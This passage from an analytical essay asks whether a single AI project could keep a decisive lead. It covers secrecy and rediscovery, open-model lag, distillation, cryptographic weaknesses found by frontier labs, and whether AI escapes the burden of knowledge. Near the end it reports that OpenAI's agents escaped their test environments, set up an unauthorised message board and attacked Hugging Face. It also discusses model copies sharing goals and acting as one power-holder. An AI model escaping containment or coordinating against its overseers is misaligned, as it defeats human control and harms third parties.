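At first, an idea stays secret for two years on average, which gives 40/50 × 2, or 1.6 years. The table compares this with three ways research might speed up.

| What becomes ten times faster | Secret ideas found per year | Average time an idea stays secret | Stock of secret ideas | Rival's ideas per year | Lead in time |
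|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 2 years | 80 | 50 | 1.6 years |
| Discovery and all losses | 400 | 0.2 years | 80 | 500 | 0.16 years |
| Discovery only | 400 | 2 years | 800 | 500 | 1.6 years |
| Discovery and rediscovery, but not leaks | 400 | 0.7 years | 286 | 500 | 0.57 years |

Faster research does not change the lead in time if it helps the front-runner and the rival equally. The lead depends on how long ideas stay secret. If secrets get out ten times faster, the lead shrinks from 1.6 years to about two months. If they last as long as before, the front-runner is still 1.6 years ahead, but that lead now contains ten times as many ideas, which the rival would have needed 16 years to find at its old pace.

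Even that falls short of Kokotajlo's 30 years. Reaching 30 years would require discovery to become about 19 times faster without secrets getting out any faster.

The stock of secrets also takes time to grow. Just after discovery speeds up, the front-runner still has only 80, so its lead drops to 0.16 years, as Kokotajlo's correction implies. If secrets last as long as before, the lead recovers to about 0.7 years after one year and 1.1 years after two. A takeoff as short as the one in Bostrom's example would end before the lead had mostly recovered.

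The last row of the table is probably the most realistic. Rediscovery is a form of research, so anything that speeds up research should speed up rediscovery too. Leaks also depend on people changing jobs, talking to friends and working for foreign governments, and Kokotajlo expected these to increase only a little. The row assumes that the front-runner originally lost 10% of its stock each year to rediscovery and 40% to leaks. The higher the share lost to rediscovery, the more the lead shrinks.

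Kokotajlo was not very confident about leaks, because AI might make spying easier or harder. One reader suggested that even a rival that stole the leader's source code might not learn to use it as skilfully as the leader within a few months. Someone else replied that this learning would probably speed up along with innovation, but that engineers might still need time to develop an intuition for the technology.

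The illustration also assumes that losses are steady, but some could be sudden. One theft could end a lead that had taken years to build, because a trained AI model is a set of files, and a thief who copied them would benefit from many secret ideas at once without having to understand any of them.

### How close AI developers are now

The leading AI companies are close together. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one index and tracks which language model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of these later leads, at 98 days.

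These figures are for individual models, and a company can stay ahead for longer by replacing its own best model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 overtook it, while OpenAI as a company led for 194 days in a row. However, the index counts even tiny differences in score, and some leading models were ahead by less than the margin of error.

Differences between models are also small when people compare their answers without a fixed test. Stanford HAI (2026) reports Elo ratings from such comparisons as of March 2026, with Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that people would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was at 1,424, which means that people would prefer Anthropic's model to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

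The other common comparison is between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. Epoch AI counted a model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower, and a stricter rule gives a lag of six months. The average lag between 2023 and October 2025 was three months.

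Other estimates vary with the test used. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to the tests they can see. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

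Hacking is one of the skills most relevant to power. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, with earlier closed models and finds a lag of six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Even a model that far behind can be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

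A lead that looks large in benchmark scores can look much smaller when measured in time. 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index in early December 2026, while OpenAI and Google each had a model at 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, ranking twelfth. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the same model only 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Part of the gap in scores comes from a harder version of the index introduced in October. Kimi had ranked fourth on the previous version.

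Most of these lags are between three and ten months, at the lower end of the range that Kokotajlo thought might be decisive. The leaders' advantage over one another is usually even shorter. A four-month lead would equal 33 years of industrial-era progress if AI made progress 100 times faster, but only about three years if AI made it 10 times faster.

Public scores may understate real leads, because companies do not release all their best models. A company could be months ahead in private while its products appear level with everyone else's.

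### How followers catch up

Followers catch up despite having far fewer computing resources. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

AI companies learn a great deal from published work, gossip and researchers who change employers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, several companies released their own within months, some using several times less computing power. Just learning that something is possible helps, because a company can then commit money to an approach that had seemed too risky.

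Ideas also flow from followers to leading companies, which read the followers' papers and hire their researchers. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas helps followers enough to make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Copying also takes time, even when the follower knows exactly what to do. If a training run lasts three months, the leader has three more months to move ahead.

That delay does not depend on secrecy, so the illustration above leaves it out. The delay might shrink if AI improves the training process, but the follower would still need the computers. As with the navies, a shortage of infrastructure can preserve a lead after the design is known.

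Followers can gain more from *distillation*, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower gets some of the stronger model's ability without seeing how the leader trained it. In one set of experiments, the original DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on a difficult science test. A smaller model trained on its outputs scored 62.1%, and a very small one scored 33.8%.

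Epoch AI estimates that distillation might let a follower match a leader's broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Distillation takes surprisingly little data, since about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of distilling its models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that an American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

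Distillation makes it hard to earn money from a model without helping rivals, because customers may use the answers they pay for to train their own models. A company can avoid this by keeping its best model for its own research or selling access only to selected customers. 祁 argues that American companies are already trying to limit the spread of their models' abilities, which forces followers to rely more on their own computing power, data and methods.

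Outright theft is harder to measure, since a successful thief has no reason to announce it. Any theft that helped followers would have shortened the lags between public models, so we can't use those lags to estimate how long a well-protected lead would last.

A front-runner could also use its best model to speed up its own research. Suppose this makes its researchers ten times as productive as a rival's, and the rival is four months behind. In four months, the front-runner does as much research as the rival would do in more than three years at its current speed. But once the rival has an equally good model, it can repeat that work in four months. The front-runner has many more ideas by then, but its lead is still four months. It needs to turn those ideas into power before the rival catches up, or use them to slow the rival down.

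### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are as old as the cryptographic systems.

This is close to the kind of discovery that premise 2 describes. Its importance was obvious in advance, and two competitors made it at roughly the same time. It also happened in a field where one secret might give its owner great power, since a company or government that could read other people's messages would have an advantage for as long as nobody else knew about it.

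The weaknesses had always been there, so the companies probably found them when they did because their models had become good enough. If so, two companies with models of similar ability will tend to make such discoveries at about the same time. If one of them had been a year ahead, it might have known about the weaknesses for a year before anyone else.

However, the statement does not show how close together the discoveries were. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates, and they do not say whether they found the same weaknesses. The phrase "in recent months" would fit a gap of either two weeks or five months, but only the shorter gap would leave a front-runner with almost no time to act.

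The discoverers' lead would also end once everyone else changed their defences, even if nobody repeated the discovery. Newer cryptographic standards rely on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and they support the American government's call for others to hurry too. Once everyone has switched, the secret will be of little use for reading new messages, though it may still help with old ones that somebody has stored.

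The companies chose to warn people, but a project seeking power might have kept quiet, as Britain's cryptographers did about public-key methods. Publishing a warning without the method gives defenders time, but other researchers also learn from it that there is something to find.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether they can "blow up", producing infinite speeds. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

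The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. As Live Science (2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up without any outside force.

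If OpenAI is right, two groups independently made closely related discoveries within a few months of each other, and Buckmaster and Alpöge could not have kept their lead for long whatever they did. If Buckmaster is right, a leak helped the second group to publish first, and he and Alpöge might have kept their lead by being more careful about secrecy.

Such a case is hard to settle from outside, because neither group has to copy a proof to benefit from the other's work. Hearing that a method looks promising may be enough, since it saves months of trying methods that fail. With thousands of agents, a company could follow up such a hint in days, so a rumour that would once have been nearly useless to a rival might now be enough to end a lead.

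The dispute also raises a concern about AI tools, because researchers who describe their problem to a company's model send information about unpublished work to the company's computers. A company that misused this information could learn from its rivals and customers while keeping its own work secret. Whatever happened in this case, a project that wants to protect a discovery has good reason to avoid its competitors' models.

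### Whether similar AI systems make the same discoveries

Merton explained multiple discoveries partly by the knowledge scientists share. AI systems may share more knowledge than scientists do. The leading language models learn from much of the same public text and use related methods. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, makes them more alike. Companies also choose the same problems. Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, so both were examining cryptography when they found the weaknesses.

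Suppose two companies each have a 50% chance of solving a problem. If their chances are independent, both solve it 25% of the time, exactly one does 50% of the time, and neither does 25% of the time. Now suppose their models are so similar that both solve it 40% of the time. Then exactly one solves it 20% of the time, and neither does 40% of the time. If one company solves the problem, the chance that the other does too is now 80% instead of 50%.

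Nobody knows how similar the ideas from real AI systems are. Similar test scores aren't enough to show similar ideas, because two models can be equally good at research and still produce different ones. Companies can also give their models different problems and private data, and run each model many times to get a wider range of attempts. If companies publish less, their methods may grow further apart, as the work of scientists on opposite sides did during the First World War.

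Similarity also has a disadvantage for the rest of the world, because it leaves more discoveries for an outsider. Suppose a third company uses an unrelated method and also has a 50% chance of solving each problem. It is the only one to solve 12.5% of the problems if the first two companies are independent, and 20% if they are similar. Two similar companies are unlikely to rediscover those solutions soon, because their models tend to fail on the same problems.

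## Whether AI systems carry a burden of knowledge

Premise 4 is that AI systems face the same limits as human researchers. One way to test this is with Jones's model, which derives the burden of knowledge from three assumptions about people. It assumes that everyone is born knowing nothing, that learning takes up years of a short career, and that a person who studies more fields learns less about each.

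### Three assumptions about learners

Every new researcher has to learn calculus from the beginning, even though millions of people already know it. But anyone who has a trained AI model's files can copy them, and each copy begins with everything the original learned. The first assumption therefore applies only to the original.

The inventors Jones studied got their first patent at about 29, which leaves perhaps 35 years of work. Training a large model takes months, and its copies can then run day and night, but the model is usually in use for only a year or two before a better one replaces it.

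The third assumption fits AI better. Like the cost of education in Jones's model, (b × D)^ε, the cost of training rises with the amount of material, so covering every field is expensive. But the company pays this cost once for all the copies.

Suppose, with invented figures, that training a model costs $10 billion and educating a human researcher costs $500,000.

| Copies at work | Training cost per copy | Education cost per human researcher |
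|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $500,000 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $500,000 |
| 20,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 million | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| 10 million | $1,000 | $500,000 |

The table overstates the model's cost advantage, because a person uses an education for about 35 years, which brings its cost to roughly $14,300 per year of work. If a better model replaces this one after a year, the company needs to run 700,000 copies to bring the training cost per copy down to the same level. A company with a few thousand copies would pay far more for each copy's knowledge than a university does for each person's.

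Copying also changes how much it pays to learn. A person in Jones's model compares the cost of extra breadth with what it adds to one income. The owner of n copies collects the extra income n times. If a copy with breadth b earns A × b^β, the owner chooses b to maximise

n × A × b^β − (b × D)^ε

When ε is greater than β, the best choice of b is proportional to

n^(1/(ε − β))

until b reaches 1, the whole circle of knowledge. With the earlier made-up values of 2 for ε and 1 for β, twice as many copies justify twice the breadth. Even if learning gets expensive much faster, with an ε of 5, a million copies justify about 32 times the breadth that one would. If a single learner would do best to cover 5% of the circle, the owner of a million copies should train them on all of it.

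This is the case Jones set aside, in which nobody specialises. With enough copies, it holds even if the cost of learning rises steeply. The calculation assumes that extra copies don't get in each other's way. A million copies with identical knowledge might often duplicate one another's work, and the owner would then gain less from each.

Deeper knowledge would still raise training costs. If D doubled and ε were 2, training on the same share of the circle would cost $40 billion instead of $10 billion, or an extra $30,000 per copy for a million copies. The burden of knowledge would then raise the owner's costs, but it would no longer be a reason for each worker to know less.

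### What Jones expects from AI

In *AI in Research & Development*, an April talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) gave his view of whether AI escapes the burden of knowledge. He compared research to walking down an endless corridor of closed doors, where most open onto a broom closet and a few onto a palace. Human experts mainly try the doors near their own field, and they do worse when they go further away. He cited work by Hill and colleagues on this "pivot penalty", which shows that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their papers and patents have. The penalty grew between the 1970s and the 2010s.

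Large language models learn from all available text, so Jones thinks they have far more ideas to combine than any person. They also answer each question very cheaply. He concluded that AI might overcome some of the limits on human creativity. Premise 1 rests on Jones's theory, but he does not simply extend that theory to machines, so premise 4 needs other support.

But his best examples of discovery were specialised programs. AlphaFold only predicts protein shapes. GNoME, another Google DeepMind program, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew of. Jones was more cautious about general language models, which can connect distant fields but make mistakes. He also expects experiments and other slow steps to hold research back even if AI produces plenty of good ideas.

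General models have already made their own discoveries in mathematics. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) reports that a system built on a language model solved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, and that a public list now records dozens of open problems that AI has fully solved. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. These results count against the idea that a system has to be narrow to reach the frontier, at least in subjects where most of the work is reasoning about written material.

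### Errors at the edge of knowledge

Jones worries most about mistakes outside the user's own expertise, since an answer can sound right to someone who can't check it. Getting 2% of the questions wrong is a very good exam result, but a rocket with 2% of its parts faulty may not fly. If a project has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets the whole project right only 36% of the time.

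AI systems are also more likely to make errors on subjects about which little has been written. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) point out in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that language models have trouble learning facts that appear rarely in their training data. Such facts are common at the research frontier, because a new result may appear in only one or two papers.

The models of late 2026 still give confident wrong answers, but these matter less when they are easy to detect. The proof of Erdős problem 728 was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With a checker like that, a model can fail repeatedly without doing much harm. If each attempt at the 50-step project has an independent 36% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 90%.

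Few other subjects have anything comparable. A biologist may need months in the laboratory to find out whether a proposed drug works, and a model's argument about an unfamiliar disease may need to be judged by a specialist, who still carries the human burden of knowledge. A project whose AI works in every field might therefore need human experts in every field to check the results, until it can automate the checking.

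### Attention and learning after training

A model may have learned from millions of papers, but it can closely consider only a small fraction of them at once. The text it can take into account while answering is its *context*. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the limit in 2025 at about 200,000 to 1 million tokens, or several hundred to a couple of thousand pages. If a paper takes up 10,000 tokens, a million tokens hold 100 papers. Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, counts 126 million peer-reviewed papers in one database, so reading them all closely would take more than a million contexts.

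This is still much more than a person can keep in mind, and developers have ways around the limit. A model can search a large collection and retrieve only the passages it needs. A company can also divide a problem among many agents, as OpenAI did when 10,000 of them worked on Navier–Stokes. Dividing the work brings back some of the difficulties of a human team, because agents have to pass on results that others may need. But Jones's researchers have to form teams because their educations differ, and the agents don't need different educations.

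Learning after training is harder. A researcher who spends ten years in a laboratory develops a sense of which experiments are worth trying, but companies normally stop changing a model's internal settings before they release it. A copy of the model can read a paper that came out yesterday, but it loses what it worked out when the task ends unless the system saves notes.

The company can also train the next model on records of what the copies did. If 100,000 copies each spend a month on a different problem, the records cover more than 8,000 years of work. No human could learn from that much experience, although nobody knows how much of its value the records preserve. New models appear every few months, so this limit looks more like a delay than a permanent barrier.

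### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A model trained on all the world's text learns only what people have written down. *Disjunctive AI scenarios* quotes Vinding's argument that "the majority of what humans do in the economy is not written down". His examples include which way to turn the knobs on an oil rig and how to read a face. People who have this *tacit knowledge* often can't explain what they are doing. Vinding thinks others can acquire it only through trial and error, rather than by reasoning from general principles. Any system that expands the economy would therefore have to work with the people who already have it.

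Sotala replied in 2017 that tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, which AI was quickly becoming good at. Computers already recognised faces better than people and were beginning to match them at interpreting expressions. DeepMind's software had also made Google's data centres 15% more energy-efficient, even though engineers had already worked hard to reduce their power use.

The main obstacle was data. Sotala cites a rule of thumb that a system needed at least 10 million labelled examples to match a person. He expected companies to collect them, because every improvement in pattern recognition makes data more valuable. DeepMind, for example, could identify where its system lacked information and might ask Google to install more sensors. He also expected companies to eventually reorganise themselves around AI, which would make the old know-how unnecessary. Amazon was already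 arranging its warehouses in an order that made little sense to the workers, who followed directions from the software.

Language models have strengthened part of this reply. They learned to hold a conversation and write in a given style, which are largely tacit skills in people, without anyone labelling millions of examples of each. But Sotala assumed that several decades of automation would come before human-level AI, leaving plenty of time to install the sensors. AI was solving open research problems within nine years. Much of what oil workers and laboratory technicians know is probably still unrecorded, so to do without them soon, a project would have to get that knowledge another way.

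But tacit knowledge does not burden AI in the same way it burdens people. An apprentice technician takes years to learn the master's skill, and so does the next apprentice. Once one AI system has learned a skill from recordings or practice, other systems can copy it. Tacit knowledge limits what AI can do at first, but it does not force each copy to specialise.

### Whether one organisation could gather dispersed knowledge

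In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek made the broader argument that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because the necessary knowledge is spread among millions of people and much of it concerns particular times and places. For example, a shopkeeper knows what the neighbours like, and a haulier knows which lorry is half empty today. Even if they could all send their knowledge to the planner, no single mind could process it.

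Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether AI removes both obstacles. In their model, a headquarters deals with several local managers. A café manager might know the tastes of the neighbourhood. If she can't transfer this knowledge, it is better for her to own the café, because ownership gives her more reason to keep learning. If AI can turn the knowledge into data, headquarters can own both the data and the café, and coordinate the café with the others.

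Central ownership is certain to be better in their model if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

N is the number of local units, and K is how many of them headquarters can process. λ (lambda), which had a different meaning in the discussion of multiple discovery, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs the units together. α (alpha) is the share of a manager's productivity that would remain without headquarters. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.5. If headquarters can process only ten cafés, λ has to be about 15 to satisfy the condition. If it can process all 100, λ only has to be just over 1.5. AI raises K, which makes centralisation more attractive.

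Walmart started centralizing decisions long before language models. In 1987 it began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central managers came to decide what each shop would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to take this much further, making companies larger and giving local managers less freedom.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why some decisions would stay local. In 2025, people were better at folding laundry and at judging rare medical cases, though robots have improved since. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect there to be fewer such tasks as AI improves. A rover on Mars has to act before instructions from Earth can arrive. The law may require a human judge or pilot, and people may prefer one even where it does not.

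Their model predicts bigger companies, but not a single company that knows everything. Walmart's sales records, for example, help its headquarters but not its competitors. AI could centralise the knowledge inside each organisation while leaving it divided between organisations, so a front-runner would still have to buy or steal what the others had recorded.

### Research teams since ChatGPT

Jones expects AI to make research teams smaller, other things being equal, because it can supply some of the expertise that teammates supply now. He thinks it will be a long time before one person could design a jet engine, which by his account takes people from 30 different PhD disciplines. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) notes that there is still little large-scale evidence on how language models have changed the way research is organised,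 and that the evidence so far is mixed.

Matsui looked for the change among papers with a single author. He analysed more than 300 million works in 26 fields and compared the trend in solo authorship before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The share of solo papers had been falling for decades. Among peer-reviewed papers, the trend shifted upwards in 23 fields, and the change was statistically significant in 22. In most of these fields the decline only slowed or stopped, but in 11 the solo share began to grow.

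The change was around 1.7 percentage points a year in mathematics, psychology and computer science, but close to zero in chemistry and physics, where researchers depend on laboratories and large instruments. Engineering had the largest change, at 2.5 points, but this fell to 0.65 when Matsui counted only journals and conferences that the database had covered throughout. The shift also appeared among authors who had never published alone before.

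One of his results fits poorly with the idea that AI has lifted the burden of knowledge. People who wrote solo papers after 2022 covered a 23% narrower range of subjects than those who kept writing with others, and they stayed just as close to their earlier work. If AI had given them an expert in every field, they might have been expected to branch out more. Matsui suggests that AI replaced co-authors' labour (coding, data analysis and writing) more than their different knowledge. However, he compared the two groups' range only after 2022, and solo authors may always have covered a narrower one.

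His evidence can't establish that AI caused the change, because other things happened at the same time, including the end of the pandemic. The rise was largest among preprints, which authors post without peer review, so some of it may come from low-quality papers that AI made easy to produce.

Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, examined who did what inside teams in 117,211 papers from *PLOS ONE*, a multidisciplinary journal that asks authors to list their contributions. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of a team credited with developing the idea fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share credited with writing by 2.7. In a team of ten, that is about one fewer person credited with the idea for every four papers. The average number of kinds of work each author took part in also fell by 0.08, from about three.

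Almost all of this change came from groups that had not published together before, while established teams kept their old division of labour. Bianchini and Coroama think AI lets researchers do more kinds of work by themselves, and that teams respond by sharing fewer tasks. Researchers may therefore specialise more even as they become able to do more. If specialisation came only from the limits of individual knowledge, one would expect nearly the opposite. But every team had access to ChatGPT from the same date, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison.

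Two other studies found slightly smaller teams among authors who were probably using AI. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, estimated from the wording how much AI had modified each of 144,930 articles from PLOS and Nature journals. They then matched articles that showed strong signs of AI writing with similar articles that did not. The articles with strong signs had 6.13 authors on average and the others 6.39, a difference of about 4%. In the Nature journals alone, the difference was not statistically significant.

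Wording is an uncertain sign of AI use. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold at a level that 5% of articles from before ChatGPT would have exceeded. If articles written without AI still exceed it at that rate, up to 46% of the Nature articles they flagged could have been written without AI, compared with about 21% in the PLOS journals. Such errors would hide part of any real difference.

*Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) compares *PLOS ONE* papers by the language of their first author. Teams led by non-native speakers of English shrank from 6.54 authors in 2022 to 6.06 in 2025, while those led by native speakers stayed at 6.61. This suggests that some teams had been including a colleague partly for help with English. No longer needing that help allows teams to be smaller, but it is little evidence about whether one person can now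 master several sciences.

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), by contrast, reports that academic teams posting AI preprints grew from an average of 3.97 authors in 2021 to about 5 in 2025. These researchers were probably among the quickest to adopt language models, so their teams should have been among the first to shrink. The finding is compatible with Matsui's, since the number of people working alone can rise while the remaining teams get bigger.

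Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, sampled 47,959 articles from six fields and estimated that teams grew by 37% between 2010 and 2022. They also tested whether team size changed differently after 2022 in subfields where a larger share of papers from 2010 to 2018 had been about AI, and found no clear relationship across 83 subfields. That share may not reflect chatbot use, because people in a subfield can use chatbots heavily without ever having studied AI.

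Nee and colleagues also tracked the range of subjects that individual researchers had published on. It was slightly wider in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2014, but the increase was no longer statistically significant when they looked at each person's last ten works instead of the last five years. Among 959 researchers who had published before 2023, those with more experience in a paper's subfield received more citations for it, while a wider range of experience made little difference.

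### A forecast that teams will grow and then shrink

Fourie's model explains how AI could make teams larger at first and smaller later. A laboratory has a leader, who supplies judgment, and other members, who carry out the work. When AI takes over some tasks, each project becomes cheaper, so the leader takes on more of them. But each project also needs fewer people. The number of members is

members = amount of work × share of tasks that people still do

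The first term rises with automation and the second falls. Fourie proves that their product has at most one peak. If AI can eventually do every task the members do, and is cheap enough for the team to grow at first, the peak comes when the automated share reaches

s* = (β − r) / (β × (1 − r))

Here β measures how quickly the laboratory's output rises with work, and r is the cost of having AI do a task as a share of what a person would cost. If β is 0.5 and r is 0.1, both within the ranges Fourie considers, a laboratory that starts with ten members changes as follows.

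| Share of tasks automated | Members besides the leader |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 50% | 17 |
| 89% | 28 |
| 95% | 24 |
| 99% | 8 |
| 100% | 0 |

Most of the decline comes at the very end. If more than 11% of the tasks always needed a person, this team would grow and never shrink. Growing teams are therefore weak evidence that AI can't replace specialists, since the model predicts growth until AI has replaced most of them.

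Fourie expects the peak to come first in algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science, where hardly any work is physical. His median forecast is early 2027 if researchers adopt AI immediately and mid-2028 if adoption takes longer. These dates depend on nearly complete adoption. When he assumes that researchers eventually use AI for between 80% and 100% of the tasks it could do, only half of his simulations have a peak.

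He found no effect of AI on team size up to the end of 2025 in 36,186 preprints by 2,279 lead researchers. The model predicts this result if few people were yet using AI for whole tasks. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026, only 20% regularly used coding agents, and most of the increase had come since late December. All the studies of teams described above are limited in the same way, because they mostly cover a period when researchers could consult a chatbot but could not yet hand over days of work to an agent.

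In Fourie's most extreme case, one person directs machines that do everything else. Such a laboratory no longer faces Jones's burden of knowledge in doing the work, but its leader still has to judge results from every field it enters. The model treats this judgment as a fixed human resource and does not cover the case where AI supplies it too.

### When every project has such a model

If AI removed the burden entirely, so that one system could work at every frontier of science, Premise 1 would no longer explain why a single project could not do so. The leading project would not necessarily pull away, though, because its rivals have models too. As Hanson argued about better software, a gain that reaches everyone leaves each project's share of the world's research unchanged.

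To pull ahead, a project needs something the others lack, such as a better model, more computers or private data. Jones suggested in his talk that people with their own data may profit most, because open models are so close behind. Training costs favour large companies, which can spread them over more copies. In the earlier illustration, training costs $1,000 per copy for a company with 10 million copies and $100,000 per copy for one with 100,000. But someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same breadth of knowledge as its developer without paying for the training.

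Lifting the burden of knowledge could even make a lead harder to keep. In the earlier example, an idea drew on 30% of the circle of knowledge, and 1,000 innovators who each knew 10% of the circle could form only 100 teams with all the knowledge it required. If each innovator had a model that covered the whole circle, all 1,000 could pursue the idea alone. A front-runner that relied on a rare combination of specialists would then face about ten times as many rivals able to find the same idea.

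## What counts as a single agent

A company that runs a million copies of one model has one agent or a million, depending on what "agent" means. The word can refer to three things. A *mind* is something that learns and reasons as a unit, such as a person or one running copy of a model. A project, as before, works under one chain of command. A *holder of power* is whoever can decide how to use a group's combined abilities and get others to carry out the decision.

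Premise 1 concerns minds, because it limits how much one learner can know. Premise 2 concerns projects, since two colleagues who make the same discovery do not end their employer's lead. The conclusion concerns holders of power. If "agent" covers all three, a bad argument can look like a good one:

- No single agent can master all of science.
- An agent would have to master all of science to dominate the world.
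- Therefore no single agent will dominate the world.

The argument uses "agent" in two senses, to mean a mind in its first line and a holder of power in its last. A state can use all of science even if no single citizen understands all of it. Even a democratic world republic, with its billions of minds, could be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

### Four cases

The American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. Nobody could have mastered all the work, yet one government owned the result. The evidence on team size correctly implies that such a project needs many specialists, but it gives no reason to think that many people will control what they build.

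A large staff can also restrain its employer because people can resign, refuse or reveal secrets. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, and his colleague Klaus Fuchs passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The need for many specialists therefore offers some protection against domination, but only while those specialists are human or have a similar ability to refuse.

Copies of one model are many minds in that each works on its own task and learns different things from it, but the same training shaped all their goals. If each copy's goal is to serve its user, copies that work for rival companies will compete. If their shared goal is a particular outcome for the world, they could hold power as a single agent even while taking orders from different customers. We can't tell these cases apart by counting copies, so team size isn't evidence against domination here either.

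A swarm of agents run by one company normally adds to that company's power, however many agents it contains. But the company can lose control of the swarm, as OpenAI did for several days in July 2026. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments and set up an unauthorised message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called these "dangerous actions that no human directed".

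Only a market of agents that serve different people has many holders of power from the start. This counts against domination by one of them, because the agents have different loyalties and not because there are many of them. This protection is weaker if most of the agents run on one company's model, because that company could change their behaviour with an update.

### The claim that intelligence will be plural

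*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) rejects the idea of a single mind that improves itself until it surpasses everyone. It argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds together. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members could. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their effect on the whole economy.

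They expect the next leap to involve eight billion people and a far larger number of AI agents. Agents can already copy themselves, give the copies parts of a task and combine the results. On this view, policies designed to stop a single all-powerful AI may target "a technology that may never exist".

Their experimental evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The study used 8,262 problems to compare two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models built from the same base models. Another language model checked their written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective and open disagreement. After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than the ordinary version's to contain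 questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. In one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five voices, including a sceptical one that kept rechecking assumptions.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether this helps. Inside a smaller model, they found a pattern of activity linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and it fell to 23.8% when they pushed the pattern in the opposite direction. They also trained a small model with rewards only for correct answers in the right format, and its output began to include self-questioning and argument.

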